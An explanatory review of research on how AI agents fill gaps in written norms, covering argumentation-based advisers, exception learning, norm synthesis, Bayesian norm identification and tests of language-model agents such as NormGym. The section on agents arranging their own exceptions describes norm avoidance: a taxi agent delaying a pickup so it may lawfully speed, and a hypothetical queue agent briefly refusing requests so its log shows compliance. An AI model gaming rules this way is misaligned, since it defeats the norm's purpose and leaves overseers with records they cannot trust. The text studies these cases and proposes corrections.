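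Two sets of arguments survive. Within each set, no argument attacks another, and the set can counter every attack from outside. Both sets contain the observation, but one also contains the legal argument, and the other contains the parents' and manufacturer's arguments. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the norms, in this case legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health.

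They also need a rule for comparing sets of values. Under one rule, a set is at least as good as its rival if, for every value in the rival, it contains a value ranked at least as high. The legal side wins because legality outranks everything on the other side, so the house alerts the police. Under another rule, a set is at least as good as its rival if the rival contains at least one value that nothing in the set ranks below. This produces a tie because both sides include health, the lowest value. If autonomy were ranked highest, the house would not alert the police under the first rule. The paper assumes that someone has supplied the ranking, so the hardest moral question in the example is settled before the program runs.

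*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a later version of Jiminy that takes up to three steps. The program first checks whether the existing arguments resolve the matter. If they don't, it pools the stakeholders' norms. If that also fails, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the circumstances.

Pooling norms from different sources is the most useful step for filling gaps, because together they can settle a case that none of them settles alone. Suppose the manufacturer requires someone to inspect the printer every 6 hours during a long job, and the landlord bars everyone from the building between 21:00 and 9:00. Neither norm sets a 30-hour limit, but together they rule out Jonas's print.

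Jiminy works only if someone has already written each stakeholder's norms in logical form. Alcaraz adds that stakeholders may hold back arguments because the others would see those arguments. Jiminy also has to do its heaviest computing while the agent is waiting to act, and it can't learn from what happens afterwards.

### Advisers for a learning agent

In Alcaraz's own architecture, π-NoCCHIO, similar advisers oversee a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. After each action, the advisers, which are programs that represent the stakeholders, examine the result and check whether each norm applies or an exception defeats it.

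One of the thesis's examples is a self-driving taxi under a norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company's adviser attacks the norm with the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, since taxis need to let passengers in and out. The police adviser attacks that argument when there is a parking space nearby. If the taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park, the graph looks like this, with each arrow standing for an attack:

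parking space nearby → the vehicle is a taxi → no stopping on the road

The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it accepts the parking argument and therefore rejects the taxi argument. Nothing else attacks the norm, so the norm applies and the taxi has violated it. If there were no parking space nearby, the program would accept the taxi argument and the norm would not apply. The set of arguments it ends up accepting is called the grounded extension, and every graph has exactly one.

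The agent receives −1 for each violation, separately from the reward for its task, and learns to predict both totals. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the most rewarding of them. In one illustration, stopping on the road for a customer is worth 100 points but breaks a norm. Driving to the parking space at 70 km/h is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there lawfully is worth 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, so the agent drives at 50. Alcaraz keeps the totals apart because a planner that subtracts penalties from gains, like the one by Shams and colleagues, would accept a violation whenever the gain was large enough.

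He tested the design on a simulated street grid of 10 by 10 squares. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost points for time. It could pick the passenger up on the road, which violated a norm, or at a parking space for 5 points less. Other norms forbade speeding and driving on the pavement. After 2 million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agent had learned to avoid violations and scored 77 points, out of a possible 79 without violations. In a variant that removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty and added a bonus for each pickup, it reached the maximum of 140.5. In another variant, a simulated human overseer sometimes enforced the speed limit even where an exception would have lifted it, and the agent complied.

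These are good results for a small world with three norms and two advisers. They show that an agent can learn when known exceptions apply, which is useful if its norm base has many of them. But Alcaraz wrote every norm and exception in advance, so the taxi never had to fill a gap. An agent trained this way would also need more training before it could follow a new norm, such as one the workshop manager might adopt about long jobs on Wednesday.

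### Extracting exceptions from past decisions

Writing out every exception by hand is slow, and people forget some. Alcaraz therefore built an algorithm called ARIA, which extracts exceptions from a table of past decisions. Each row lists the facts of a case and what someone decided. ARIA treats every possible fact, such as "queue = yes", as a potential argument. It starts with a graph that contains only the decision and adds attacks one at a time, searching for the graph that makes the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs tie, it chooses the one with fewer attacks. To predict a new case, it removes the arguments whose facts are absent and computes the grounded extension of what remains.

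On six standard datasets, ARIA correctly predicted an average of 91.5% of cases held out of training. A common statistical classifier did better on three datasets and worse on three. ARIA's advantage is that a person can read its graph. But the datasets covered congressional votes, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, so the results are weak evidence of how well ARIA would handle norms.

A seventh dataset came closer, with 200 human judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4% of the test cases. In one of them, the car could save either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. The graph selected the two, and its explanation was that they were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same in both groups.

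In the workshop, ARIA could learn from a log of the manager's decisions that long jobs have to wait unless they start at closing time, and that even those have to wait if someone has booked the printer for early the next morning. ARIA needs the basic norm to start with and enough decisions to learn from. It would also reproduce the manager's mistakes. If she had always been lenient with a friend and the log recorded names, the friend's name could become an exception, but she could see it in the graph and delete it.

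### Making norms out of conflicts

An agent can also derive a missing norm from something that went wrong. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) develops a method for systems in which agents come and go and the designer doesn't know how they will behave. A regulator, a separate program, monitors the agents for situations that someone has defined as undesirable, such as a collision between cars. It uses earlier conflicts to infer a likely cause of the new one and issues a norm against it. It then keeps, changes or drops the norm depending on how well it works.

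Suppose the workshop's regulator counts a complaint about the printer as a conflict. On Monday a member started a 20-hour print while two people were waiting, and both complained. The regulator compares the situation before and after, identifies the start of the long job as the likely cause, and forbids starting jobs of 20 hours or more while anyone is waiting. On Wednesday this norm applies to Jonas, even though the manager has never considered whether such jobs should be allowed.

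The first version of the method, BASE, aims only for norms that prevent conflicts. Its successor, IRON, also tries to keep the set of norms small so that agents have less to reason about. It scores each norm on effectiveness (whether conflicts stop when agents obey it) and necessity (whether conflicts occur when agents break it). IRON can also merge norms that have all performed well into a more general one, such as replacing separate norms against long jobs on the printer, the laser cutter and the lathe with a single norm against long jobs on any machine. It does this only with enough evidence, and returns to the narrower norms if the general one performs badly.

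Later strategies in the same family make different trade-offs. SIMON generalises more readily than IRON and then corrects overgeneralisations. LION is designed to leave agents as much freedom as possible, so it would select a ban on long jobs while someone is waiting over a ban on all long jobs. DESMON lets the designer set how much evidence the regulator needs before it adopts a norm. A framework by Morris-Martin and colleagues, which Alcaraz reviews, gives agents a larger role by letting them request norms, so Jonas could ask for an exception for exhibitions.

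Morales tested the strategies on road traffic and on an online community. In the traffic tests, the regulator produced sets of norms that prevented collisions. Alcaraz reports that IRON clearly outperformed BASE there, producing smaller and more stable sets. In the online community, the regulator worked from users' complaints about inappropriate content and issued a norm once enough users agreed it was needed. These tests are the strongest evidence that an agent can create norms that nobody wrote in advance, but traffic is an easy case because everyone agrees that a collision is bad. People in a workshop may disagree about whether a long wait is a conflict, and a regulator that counts complaints will favour whoever complains most.

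The method also needs conflicts to learn from. This is acceptable when the conflicts are over queues, but the first conflict involving fire may burn the workshop down. The method also relies on violations to test whether a norm is still necessary. If everyone obeys the norm about long jobs, or a lock enforces it, the regulator never finds out whether the workshop still needs it.

Finding the right norm can be hard even with a complete record. Alcaraz cites a proof by Dell'Anna and colleagues that it is NP-complete to find a conditional norm with a deadline, such as N2, that correctly separates good from bad behaviour in a record. This means no known method is fast in every case as the record grows. Practical systems therefore use norms that merely work well enough.

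### When the agent arranges its own exceptions

When a norm has exceptions, an agent can try to bring one about. The taxi that scored 140.5 points learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi could lawfully speed. It committed no violations, and the training had no way to detect that anything was wrong.

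Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. An agent avoids a norm if, without a legitimate reason, it causes the norm to stop applying and then does what the norm would have forbidden. Pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise counts as a legitimate reason. He also counts it as avoidance if something else suspended the norm but the agent could still have reached its goal by complying. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go outside. Such avoidance is hard to legislate against because people can lie about their motives, and many of those who adopted did want a dog.

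A designer can instead change how an artificial agent chooses actions. Alcaraz holds the agent responsible for a norm's suspension if it chose an action that made the suspension more likely than another available action would have. The agent then tries to avoid breaking the suspended norm, giving priority only to avoiding actual violations. He tested three versions on six small scenarios, each with a single correct course of action. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it can earn more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers and then speeding.

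An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one of the six scenarios. The simplest correction got four right. It failed, for example, when an obstacle blocked the road and the agent drove on the pavement although a lawful detour existed. A second version also looked for lawful routes to the goal and got five right. The third got all six right because it also let the agent benefit from an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing energy with its neighbours. Alcaraz designed the scenarios himself, and the outcome of every action in them is certain, so the perfect score shows only that the method does what he intended. The method also doesn't cover agents that suspend norms for one another.

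The risk is greater if the agent drafts the norms, because it may also control the conditions for their exceptions. Suppose the workshop agent runs the queue and its goal is to keep the printer busy. It derives the norm that long jobs may start only when nobody is waiting. At 9:55 it could stop accepting requests for ten minutes, find the queue empty at 10:00 and start Jonas's print. The three people with short jobs would still wait until Thursday afternoon, and the log would show that the agent had followed its norm.

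## How can an agent infer unwritten norms from what others do?

The workshop's regulars let short jobs go ahead of long ones, a custom that would settle Jonas's request. The agent can't derive this custom from N1 to N4, but it can infer it from who starts which jobs, who is waiting and who grumbles. Researchers call this norm identification.

An agent can also learn a norm by breaking it. It could start Jonas's print and find out from the three people in the queue that it shouldn't have. It can learn the norm without breaking it by watching how people treat one another, provided their behavior reveals it.

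### Working back from sanctions

A newcomer can often recognise a sanction before knowing which norm it enforces. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* that anyone who sees one person shouting at another understands that someone is displeased, even without hearing the words.

*Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm for inferring norms from sanctions. The agent searches a record of events for combinations that repeatedly lead up to sanctions. If littering is banned, for example, the recurring event is littering. The search uses association rule mining, a technique shops use to find out which products customers buy together.

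Obligations are harder to find because the sanction follows a missing action. In a restaurant where guests must tip, a guest who orders, eats, pays and leaves gets an angry look, while one who also tips before leaving does not. The agent has to compare the two sequences to discover that the tip was missing. In a simulated restaurant, an agent using this method identified the tipping norm and could add, remove and modify norms as it observed more.

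Once the agent has a candidate norm, it can ask a member of the group about it. A specific question such as "Do I have to wait if my job is long?" is easier to answer than "What are all your norms?", though the member may still lie or be mistaken.

The method needs sanctions, and a group that follows its norms consistently produces few. If every regular lets short jobs go first, nobody complains about a long one going ahead of them. The agent then has no sanctions to learn from, even though the norm is firmly established.

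### Working back from what people avoid

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, designed a method for groups whose members obey. It needs records of how people reached their goals and a plan library, which lists the possible ways to reach each goal. The agent then works through each record:

1. It infers from the person's actions what the goal was and which plan the person followed.
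2. It generates every other plan that starts from the same situation and reaches the same goal.
3. It concludes that nothing the person did is forbidden. Anything that people do every time they pursue this goal may be obligatory.
4. It lists whatever appears only in the alternative plans as possibly forbidden, since the person could have done it and did not.

Suppose members who share a printer can start long jobs either in the morning, while others wait, or at closing time, when the queue is empty. If they always choose closing time, an agent could infer that starting a long job while others are waiting may be prohibited, even though no one has ever complained.

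The basic method assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so the agent takes whatever people do to be allowed. If one member starts a long job on a busy morning, the agent removes the prohibition on doing so from its list. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore describe a version that compares how often people comply with a possible norm to how often they break it. If members could have started a long job while there was a queue on 14 occasions and did so on 2, the ratio is 12 to 2, or 6. The agent keeps the prohibition if the ratio exceeds a threshold set by the designer.

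The evidence for the method is limited. In an informal trial of a simpler version, a new agent on a simulated road network watched other drivers. When all of them followed the norms, it identified which places and manoeuvres were required or prohibited. After seeing only a few journeys, though, it also inferred many obligations that didn't exist.

### Weighing both kinds of evidence

Bayes' rule lets an agent combine what people do with how others react. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after some new data, D. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the workshop bans jobs over 8 hours while others wait, and H0 the hypothesis that there is no limit. If these are the only two possibilities, the rule is:

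P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) / [P(D | H1) × P(H1) + P(D | H0) × P(H0)]

P(H1) is the agent's prior, its belief in H1 before seeing the data. P(D | H1) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the data if H1 is true. Say the agent starts with priors of 0.3 for H1 and 0.7 for H0.

It then watches ten members start jobs while someone else is waiting, and all ten jobs are short. Each short job has probability 0.98 if there is a ban and 0.8 if there isn't. The probability of ten in a row is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 under H1 and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 under H0, so:

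P(H1 | ten short jobs) = (0.817 × 0.3) / (0.817 × 0.3 + 0.107 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77

An eleventh member now starts a long job. This has probability 0.02 if there is a ban (H1) and 0.2 if there isn't (H0). Someone complains about a long job with probability 0.6 under H1 and 0.05 under H0.

| What the agent sees | Likelihood under H1 | Likelihood under H0 | Belief in H1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | – | – | 0.30 |
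| ten short jobs | 0.817 | 0.107 | 0.77 |
| then a long job and a complaint | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.80 |
| or a long job and no complaint | 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.190 | 0.12 |

The long job alone would lower the agent's belief in a ban from 0.77 to about 0.25. If someone complains, the belief rises above 0.77, so a violation can leave the agent surer of the norm than before. If nobody complains, the belief falls further, to 0.12.

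The result depends heavily on how readily people complain. If the regulars dislike confrontation and object to only one forbidden job in ten, their silence after the long job lowers the agent's belief that such jobs are forbidden only from 0.25 to 0.24. An agent that assumes people speak up will treat that silence as stronger evidence of permission than it is.

People's judgements follow the same pattern. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 Americans illustrated stories about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, but raised their estimate again if a bystander then asked the person to comply. Predictions from the paper's models, which account for both norms and personal desires, correlated with participants' answers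 at between 0.83 and 0.98. For a model with norms alone, the correlations were only 0.38 for the tray and 0.46 for the litter. People apparently consider that someone might return a tray because they want to.

### Testing many norms at once

A real newcomer has far more than two hypotheses, and several norms can be in force together. Cranefield and colleagues therefore compare each candidate norm separately with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. They work with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other:

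new odds = old odds × P(D | the norm) / P(D | no norms)

The agent makes this update twice for each observation, and one of the two updates uses sanctions. In the experiments, a violation is followed by a visible reaction with probability 0.98, while a person who has done nothing wrong gets one with probability 0.01. A reaction straight after a suspected violation therefore multiplies the odds by 98, and the absence of a reaction divides them by about 50. The complaint in the workshop multiplied the odds by only 12, which probably better reflects how watchful real groups are.

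The other update uses the person's choice of plan, as in Oren and Meneguzzi's method. Suppose four equally good routes lead to a goal and a candidate norm rules out two of them. Without the norm, a traveller takes any given route with probability 0.25. With the norm, a traveller who almost always complies takes a given permitted route with probability nearly 0.5. Each observed trip on a permitted route therefore roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists. If the norm rules out none of the routes, the trip doesn't change the odds, since the traveller had no chance to break the norm.

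Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on simulated trips through a network of 35 points, with seven real norms hidden among 1,932 candidates. They measured precision as the share of the newcomer's own plans that complied with the real norms, and recall as the share of compliant plans that the newcomer would consider. They also tested the two older methods. After 20 observations the averages were:

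| Trips on which travellers ignored the norms | Bayesian precision / recall | Sanction mining precision / recall | Plan recognition precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred so many false norms that they rejected nearly every plan that was allowed. The inventors of those methods co-wrote the comparison, so they had little reason to make them look bad. But the test favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated travellers chose their routes exactly as its model assumes and the norms were written in its notation. Even then, about a third of the newcomer's plans broke a real norm. That error rate might be tolerable for low-stakes norms such as queueing at a printer, but hardly for anything dangerous.

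### Doubt about the evidence itself

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent that has seen nothing might put the chance that an action is banned at 0.5, and so might an agent that has heard five members say it is banned and five say it isn't. The first agent should look for more evidence, but the second won't learn much from an eleventh opinion.

Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these situations by giving each claim an interval. The lower end, called belief, is the weight of evidence for the claim. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. The width of the interval is the weight that supports neither side. With no evidence, the interval for the claim that an action is banned runs from 0 to 1.

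Suppose a regular tells the agent that long jobs are banned while others wait, and the agent considers her 60% reliable. It puts 0.6 on "banned" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, which gives an interval from 0.6 to 1. Then a volunteer whom it considers 50% reliable says that long jobs are fine. The theory's standard rule multiplies the weights, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest:

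- Banned: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- Allowed: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- Uncommitted: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- Contradictory, so discarded: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The remaining weights add up to 0.7. Dividing each by 0.7 gives 0.43 for a ban, 0.29 against and 0.29 uncommitted, so the interval for a ban now runs from 0.43 to 0.71. If five members on each side had spoken, each 60% reliable, the interval would shrink to between 0.497 and 0.503, and the agent would know that the group is divided.

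In 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle applied the theory to norms about which actions are appropriate in places such as a library or a boardroom. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021), Cranefield and Dhiman consider both this approach and the Bayesian one promising because neither limits the agent to one way of writing norms. A known drawback of discarding contradictions is that when reliable people flatly disagree, most of the evidence disappears and the rescaled remainder can look more decisive than it is.

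### Habits that look like obligations

To an observer, a habit can look much like an obligation. Hollander and Wu require an agent to infer norms without mistaking individual rules for them, which is hard to do from behaviour alone. For example, if everyone who uses a printer walks in through the front door, Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method would list entering by the front door as a possible obligation. They accept that many of the candidates it lists may be conventions that people follow because the alternatives are worse or don't exist.

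The workshop calculation shows how easy this mistake is to make. It assumed that a fifth of jobs would be long without a ban. If members mostly print small parts, short jobs may have probability 0.98 under H0 as well. The ten short jobs are then equally likely under both hypotheses, and the agent's belief in a ban stays at 0.3. So the evidence for the norm depended on an estimate of what people would do without one, which the agent cannot observe directly. Ten jobs from a single member who makes earrings would also be weaker evidence than ten jobs from ten members.

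Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, infer norms by modelling what agents want. Their simulated agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many or let the nearby river fill with dirt. If an agent passes up an apple it could easily have taken, it was probably following a norm.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. One norm forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer began with 68 candidate norms and assigned each a low probability. For each candidate, it worked out how the others would plan if that norm were in force, compared this prediction with what they did, and updated the norm's probability by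 Bayes' rule. It adopted every norm whose probability reached 0.95.

After 300 steps the agent had learned 83% of the real norms, whereas Oldenburg and Tan report that methods based on trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. Watching for longer had lowered this share. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the norms it had adopted were real, though it had learned only 25% of the real norms. When the others followed a single norm, only 6% of the norms the agent adopted were real.

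The newcomer inferred some false norms because it had never seen certain actions. The cleaner usually kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the dirt was above 55% and concluded that moving then was forbidden. Similarly, an agent in a workshop that has never had a power cut could infer that printing by torchlight is forbidden.

The newcomer also made the opposite mistake, doubting a norm that did exist. This norm required a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as a sign that no such norm existed, and its average belief in the norm was still only 0.4 at the end.

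Obligations also faded more easily than prohibitions. In another experiment, new agents replaced old ones at regular intervals. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its original obligations even when agents lived for 600. Only agents in a particular role could demonstrate an obligation, so newcomers saw fewer examples. Agents who were unsure of a norm also tended to abandon an obligation halfway, which gave the others less to learn from.

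None of these experiments included sanctions. Seeing how others react might have corrected several of the errors, since nobody scolds a person for moving beside a dirty river, but an unpaid cleaner may well complain. In the workshop, the agent could test a suspected habit by waiting for someone to break it and watching how the others react. If a member comes in through the loading bay and nobody objects, using the front door is probably a habit rather than a norm.

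### Several norms that fit the same record

Even an agent that observes others perfectly may be unable to tell which norm they are following. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can go from a to d through either b or c. A ban on going to b has the same effect as an obligation to go to c, so an observer cannot tell the two norms apart, however many trips it sees.

Suppose every long job the agent has seen started at closing time, with nobody waiting. This is consistent with a ban on long jobs while others wait, but also with a norm that long jobs run only overnight. Under either norm, Jonas should wait on Wednesday morning. But if someone asks for a 12-hour print at noon when nobody is waiting, only the overnight norm forbids it, and by then the agent will have chosen one of the two norms, perhaps arbitrarily.

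The agent can at least prefer simpler norms. Cranefield and Dhiman do this with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts. Each additional part lowers a norm's prior probability, so a norm starts out less probable with a redundant exception than without it. The grammar can also build norms of any length, so the designer needn't list the candidates in advance. The agent starts with a random norm and replaces one part at random, thousands of times, keeping or rejecting each change according to how well the resulting norm explains the observations.

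One experiment searched for the norm that best explained the behaviour of a simulated robot arm moving coloured blocks between three zones. The hidden norm required the robot to put the next block in zone 2 after putting a red block in zone 1, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. As long as the robot ignored the norm in no more than 25% of runs, the most probable norm the search found was the real one or an equivalent. At higher rates, the best explanation was sometimes that there was no norm. This is an encouraging result for a norm with an exception, but the experiment covered only one hidden norm and three trials at each rate.

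An equivalent norm is good enough only while the circumstances stay the same. If the only green block on the table is square, an observer can't distinguish a ban on putting green blocks in zone 1 from a ban on putting green squares there. The difference matters once someone adds a green triangle. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had a related problem because it assessed each norm as if it were the only one. Evidence for a duty to clean a river that is more than 30% dirty also counted towards a separate duty at 40%, so the newcomer could adopt both.

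If the agent had logged the manager's decisions as well as the members' behaviour, it could use a method such as ARIA, which Alcaraz built to extract exceptions. Without those records, it can ask the manager about the case where the candidate norms differ, which here is the noon print on a quiet day.

### Rules with no apparent purpose

An agent can't reliably weed out false norms by asking what each one is for, because human groups enforce many norms that have no obvious purpose. The test would separate a ban on long jobs in front of a queue, which has an obvious purpose, from a ban on moving beside a dirty river, which doesn't. But it would also reject what *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls silly rules, meaning rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Suppose the regulars at a workshop tell off anyone who doesn't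 hang the screwdrivers with their handles to the left. The screwdrivers work equally well either way, but a robot that hangs them the other way will keep annoying people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules make a group's norms easier to read. Important norms may come up rarely, and if members keep them well, a newcomer seldom sees what happens to someone who doesn't. Suppose a group has an important rule about its printer and a silly one about how to hang up screwdrivers, which members do dozens of times a day. A newcomer who sees a few people told off for hanging screwdrivers the wrong way learns that the group enforces its rules, and can reasonably expect it to enforce the printer rule too.

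The same information helps existing members when they begin to doubt one another. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes a computational experiment in which a shock reduced agents' confidence that their group could enforce its important rules. Groups that also had silly rules were better at keeping their members, provided those rules were easy enough to follow. A burdensome silly rule drives people away for no benefit. Because the groups were simulated, the result offers a possible explanation of why human groups have such rules, but doesn't prove that they need them.

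An agent that considers only useful norms will never learn the one about the handles, but if it considers every possible norm, it will adopt many that don't exist. Whether people sanction violations is a better test than whether the norm has a purpose, since people tell each other off about the screwdrivers but not about the river.

Silly rules also help researchers test whether language models can learn from a group they have just joined. A model may know from its training data that people queue, but it can't have read about a rule that someone has just invented. Wynn and colleagues and *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore test models on arbitrary norms.

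### Practices that an agent should not copy

An agent can identify a norm correctly and still be wrong to follow it. Suppose newcomers to the workshop start ten long jobs while others are waiting, and receive six complaints. Regulars do the same ten times and receive none. Every method that infers norms from sanctions would suggest a norm that newcomers, but not regulars, must give way. That norm accurately describes how the regulars behave, but it is favouritism, and the manager might be appalled to find it in the norm base.

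These algorithms can't detect the problem, because they count a complaint as evidence of a norm whether or not it is fair. Cranefield and colleagues allow for some malicious punishment, but only as random noise. They suggest that an agent might later give less weight to people who often sanction trustworthy members. This would help against one spiteful regular, but not against a prejudice that most of the regulars share. The manager therefore needs to review an inferred norm, and see the complaints it came from, before the agent acts on it.

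An agent that skips this review can also strengthen the practice it has copied. In a further experiment by Oldenburg and Tan, three agents began with no shared norms, tentatively followed their guesses and learned from watching one another. They came to agree on norms, many of them silly. Oldenburg and Tan warn that agents built to dislike breaking norms can stabilise harmful ones in the same way. If the workshop agent starts making newcomers wait for the printer, the next person to join will see this and conclude that newcomers are supposed to wait.

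## Can language-model agents pick up a group's local norms?

Most algorithms for norm identification need a designer to supply a list of candidate norms or a grammar for building them. A language model needs neither, because it can read a record of who printed what and who complained, then write its guess about the norm in ordinary words. Researchers test models on invented norms, such as a ban on moving during odd-numbered turns, to make sure that the guess comes from the group's behavior and not from training.

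These tests measure normative competence, the ability to work out which norms a group enforces and act on them. Li and colleagues describe it as noticing a sanction, attributing it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjusting one's own conduct.

### A debate that shuts out newcomers

Wynn and colleagues added a newcomer to a small group of language models that answer difficult exam questions together. Over three rounds, each agent gives an answer with its reasoning, reads the others' messages and revises its answer. The two established agents, both running on GPT-5 nano, also follow a hidden norm, such as including a smiley face in every message. If the newcomer's last message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response." The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, scores better when it can read the others' reasoning, so it has an incentive to learn the norm. At first it mostly watches,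 but it takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

Of the 48 norms, 38 are instructions such as writing fewer than 30 words or opening with "Great question!", which come from or resemble a standard test of instruction following. The other 10 use made-up words, such as "velmish" in place of "a".

A newcomer that had only a memory of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They built four:

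- **Direct Edit** shows a model transcripts of the established agents and tells it to make the message consistent with them. It never states a norm.
- **Infer + Edit** first summarises the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to comply.
- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.
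- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of its own guess and doubts, estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, and combines these into a new guess.

Direct Edit was the most reliable, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B as the module's model, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, because a wrong summary spoils every later edit. Contrastive learned some norms very well and others not at all. Theory of Mind did best on norms about symbols. In a smaller trial of six norms with Qwen3 8B, Theory of Mind followed the norm 20% of the time, compared with 2% for Infer + Edit.

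The kind of norm mattered about as much as the module. The categories below overlap.

| Kind of norm | Example | Average rate of following |
|---|---|---|
| small local addition | include a tick symbol | 61% |
| made-up word added or put in a fixed place | begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| minimum count | use "result" at least twice | 42% |
| control of the whole message | write fewer than 30 words | 32% |
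| substitution | write "drendal" for every "and" | 30% |
| exact count | use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

The paper's text and its full table give different averages for single norms (79% and 55%, respectively, for the tick), so the ranking by difficulty is more reliable than the exact rates. Some differences in the rates have little to do with difficulty. When the norm was to begin messages with "gramblix", Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit did so 62% of the time, but when the required word was "zorbax", it did so only 1.6% of the time. A model that had learned the general idea of a required opening word should have managed both.

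Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit component for norms, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that component. The prompts for three of the modules also tell the model that there is a hidden norm or criterion to find, while the memory-only newcomer is told only to re-establish dialogue if others stop engaging. Some instructions also conflict with the norms. The Theory of Mind prompts describe differences in length as irrelevant, although several norms limit length. The Contrastive module's editing prompt requires plain text without special characters, which conflicts with every norm that calls for a symbol and may explain some of the module's complete failures. Norms that require exact counts are hard to follow even for a model that knows them, so a low rate of compliance doesn't show that the model failed to infer the norm.

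### Copying the norm and everything else

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual established agents their own habits. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one agent also writes in lower case and another adds exclamation marks. No agent refused to answer a newcomer for ignoring these habits. Even so, models that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, and many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm.

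In one run, the norm required a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module correctly wrote that every response must contain the symbol, but it also listed three habits as requirements: a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". In another run, the norm required a star, but the Contrastive module named only "velmish", which was a habit.

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside. A newcomer that copies both the norm and the habits always gets an answer, so it never learns that it could drop the habits. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the established agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing twelve numbered steps. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. A selective newcomer would have kept the norm and skipped the sonnet, but accuracy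 and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the module models, both fell by more than half.

The fall was largest for the modules and models that had copied most before, which suggests that they kept copying. This evidence is indirect, because longer and messier transcripts may also have made the norm harder to find. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but in the research that Wynn and colleagues cite, they copy fewer when copying has a downside.

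In the workshop, an agent with this weakness might notice that the regular who always gets help wears a red apron, and refuse to start jobs for anyone without one. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises a related problem for groups made up only of language models. Researchers often treat the agents' converging behaviour as proof of a norm without measuring whether the agents expect that behaviour of one another.

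### Learning to behave in a café

Li and colleagues test how agents act, rather than what they write in the debate, using a simulated grid world called NormGym. Between six and ten agents share a place such as a café. Each has to reach a target, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. A language model controls the newcomer, and ordinary planning software controls the others. At each step an agent moves one square or waits. If it breaks the hidden norm, a red X that everyone can see marks it for one step. An agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for a violation, so it never gains by breaking the norm.

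Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | no one may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | the queue goes one step right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | at most two agents may be in the marked zone |

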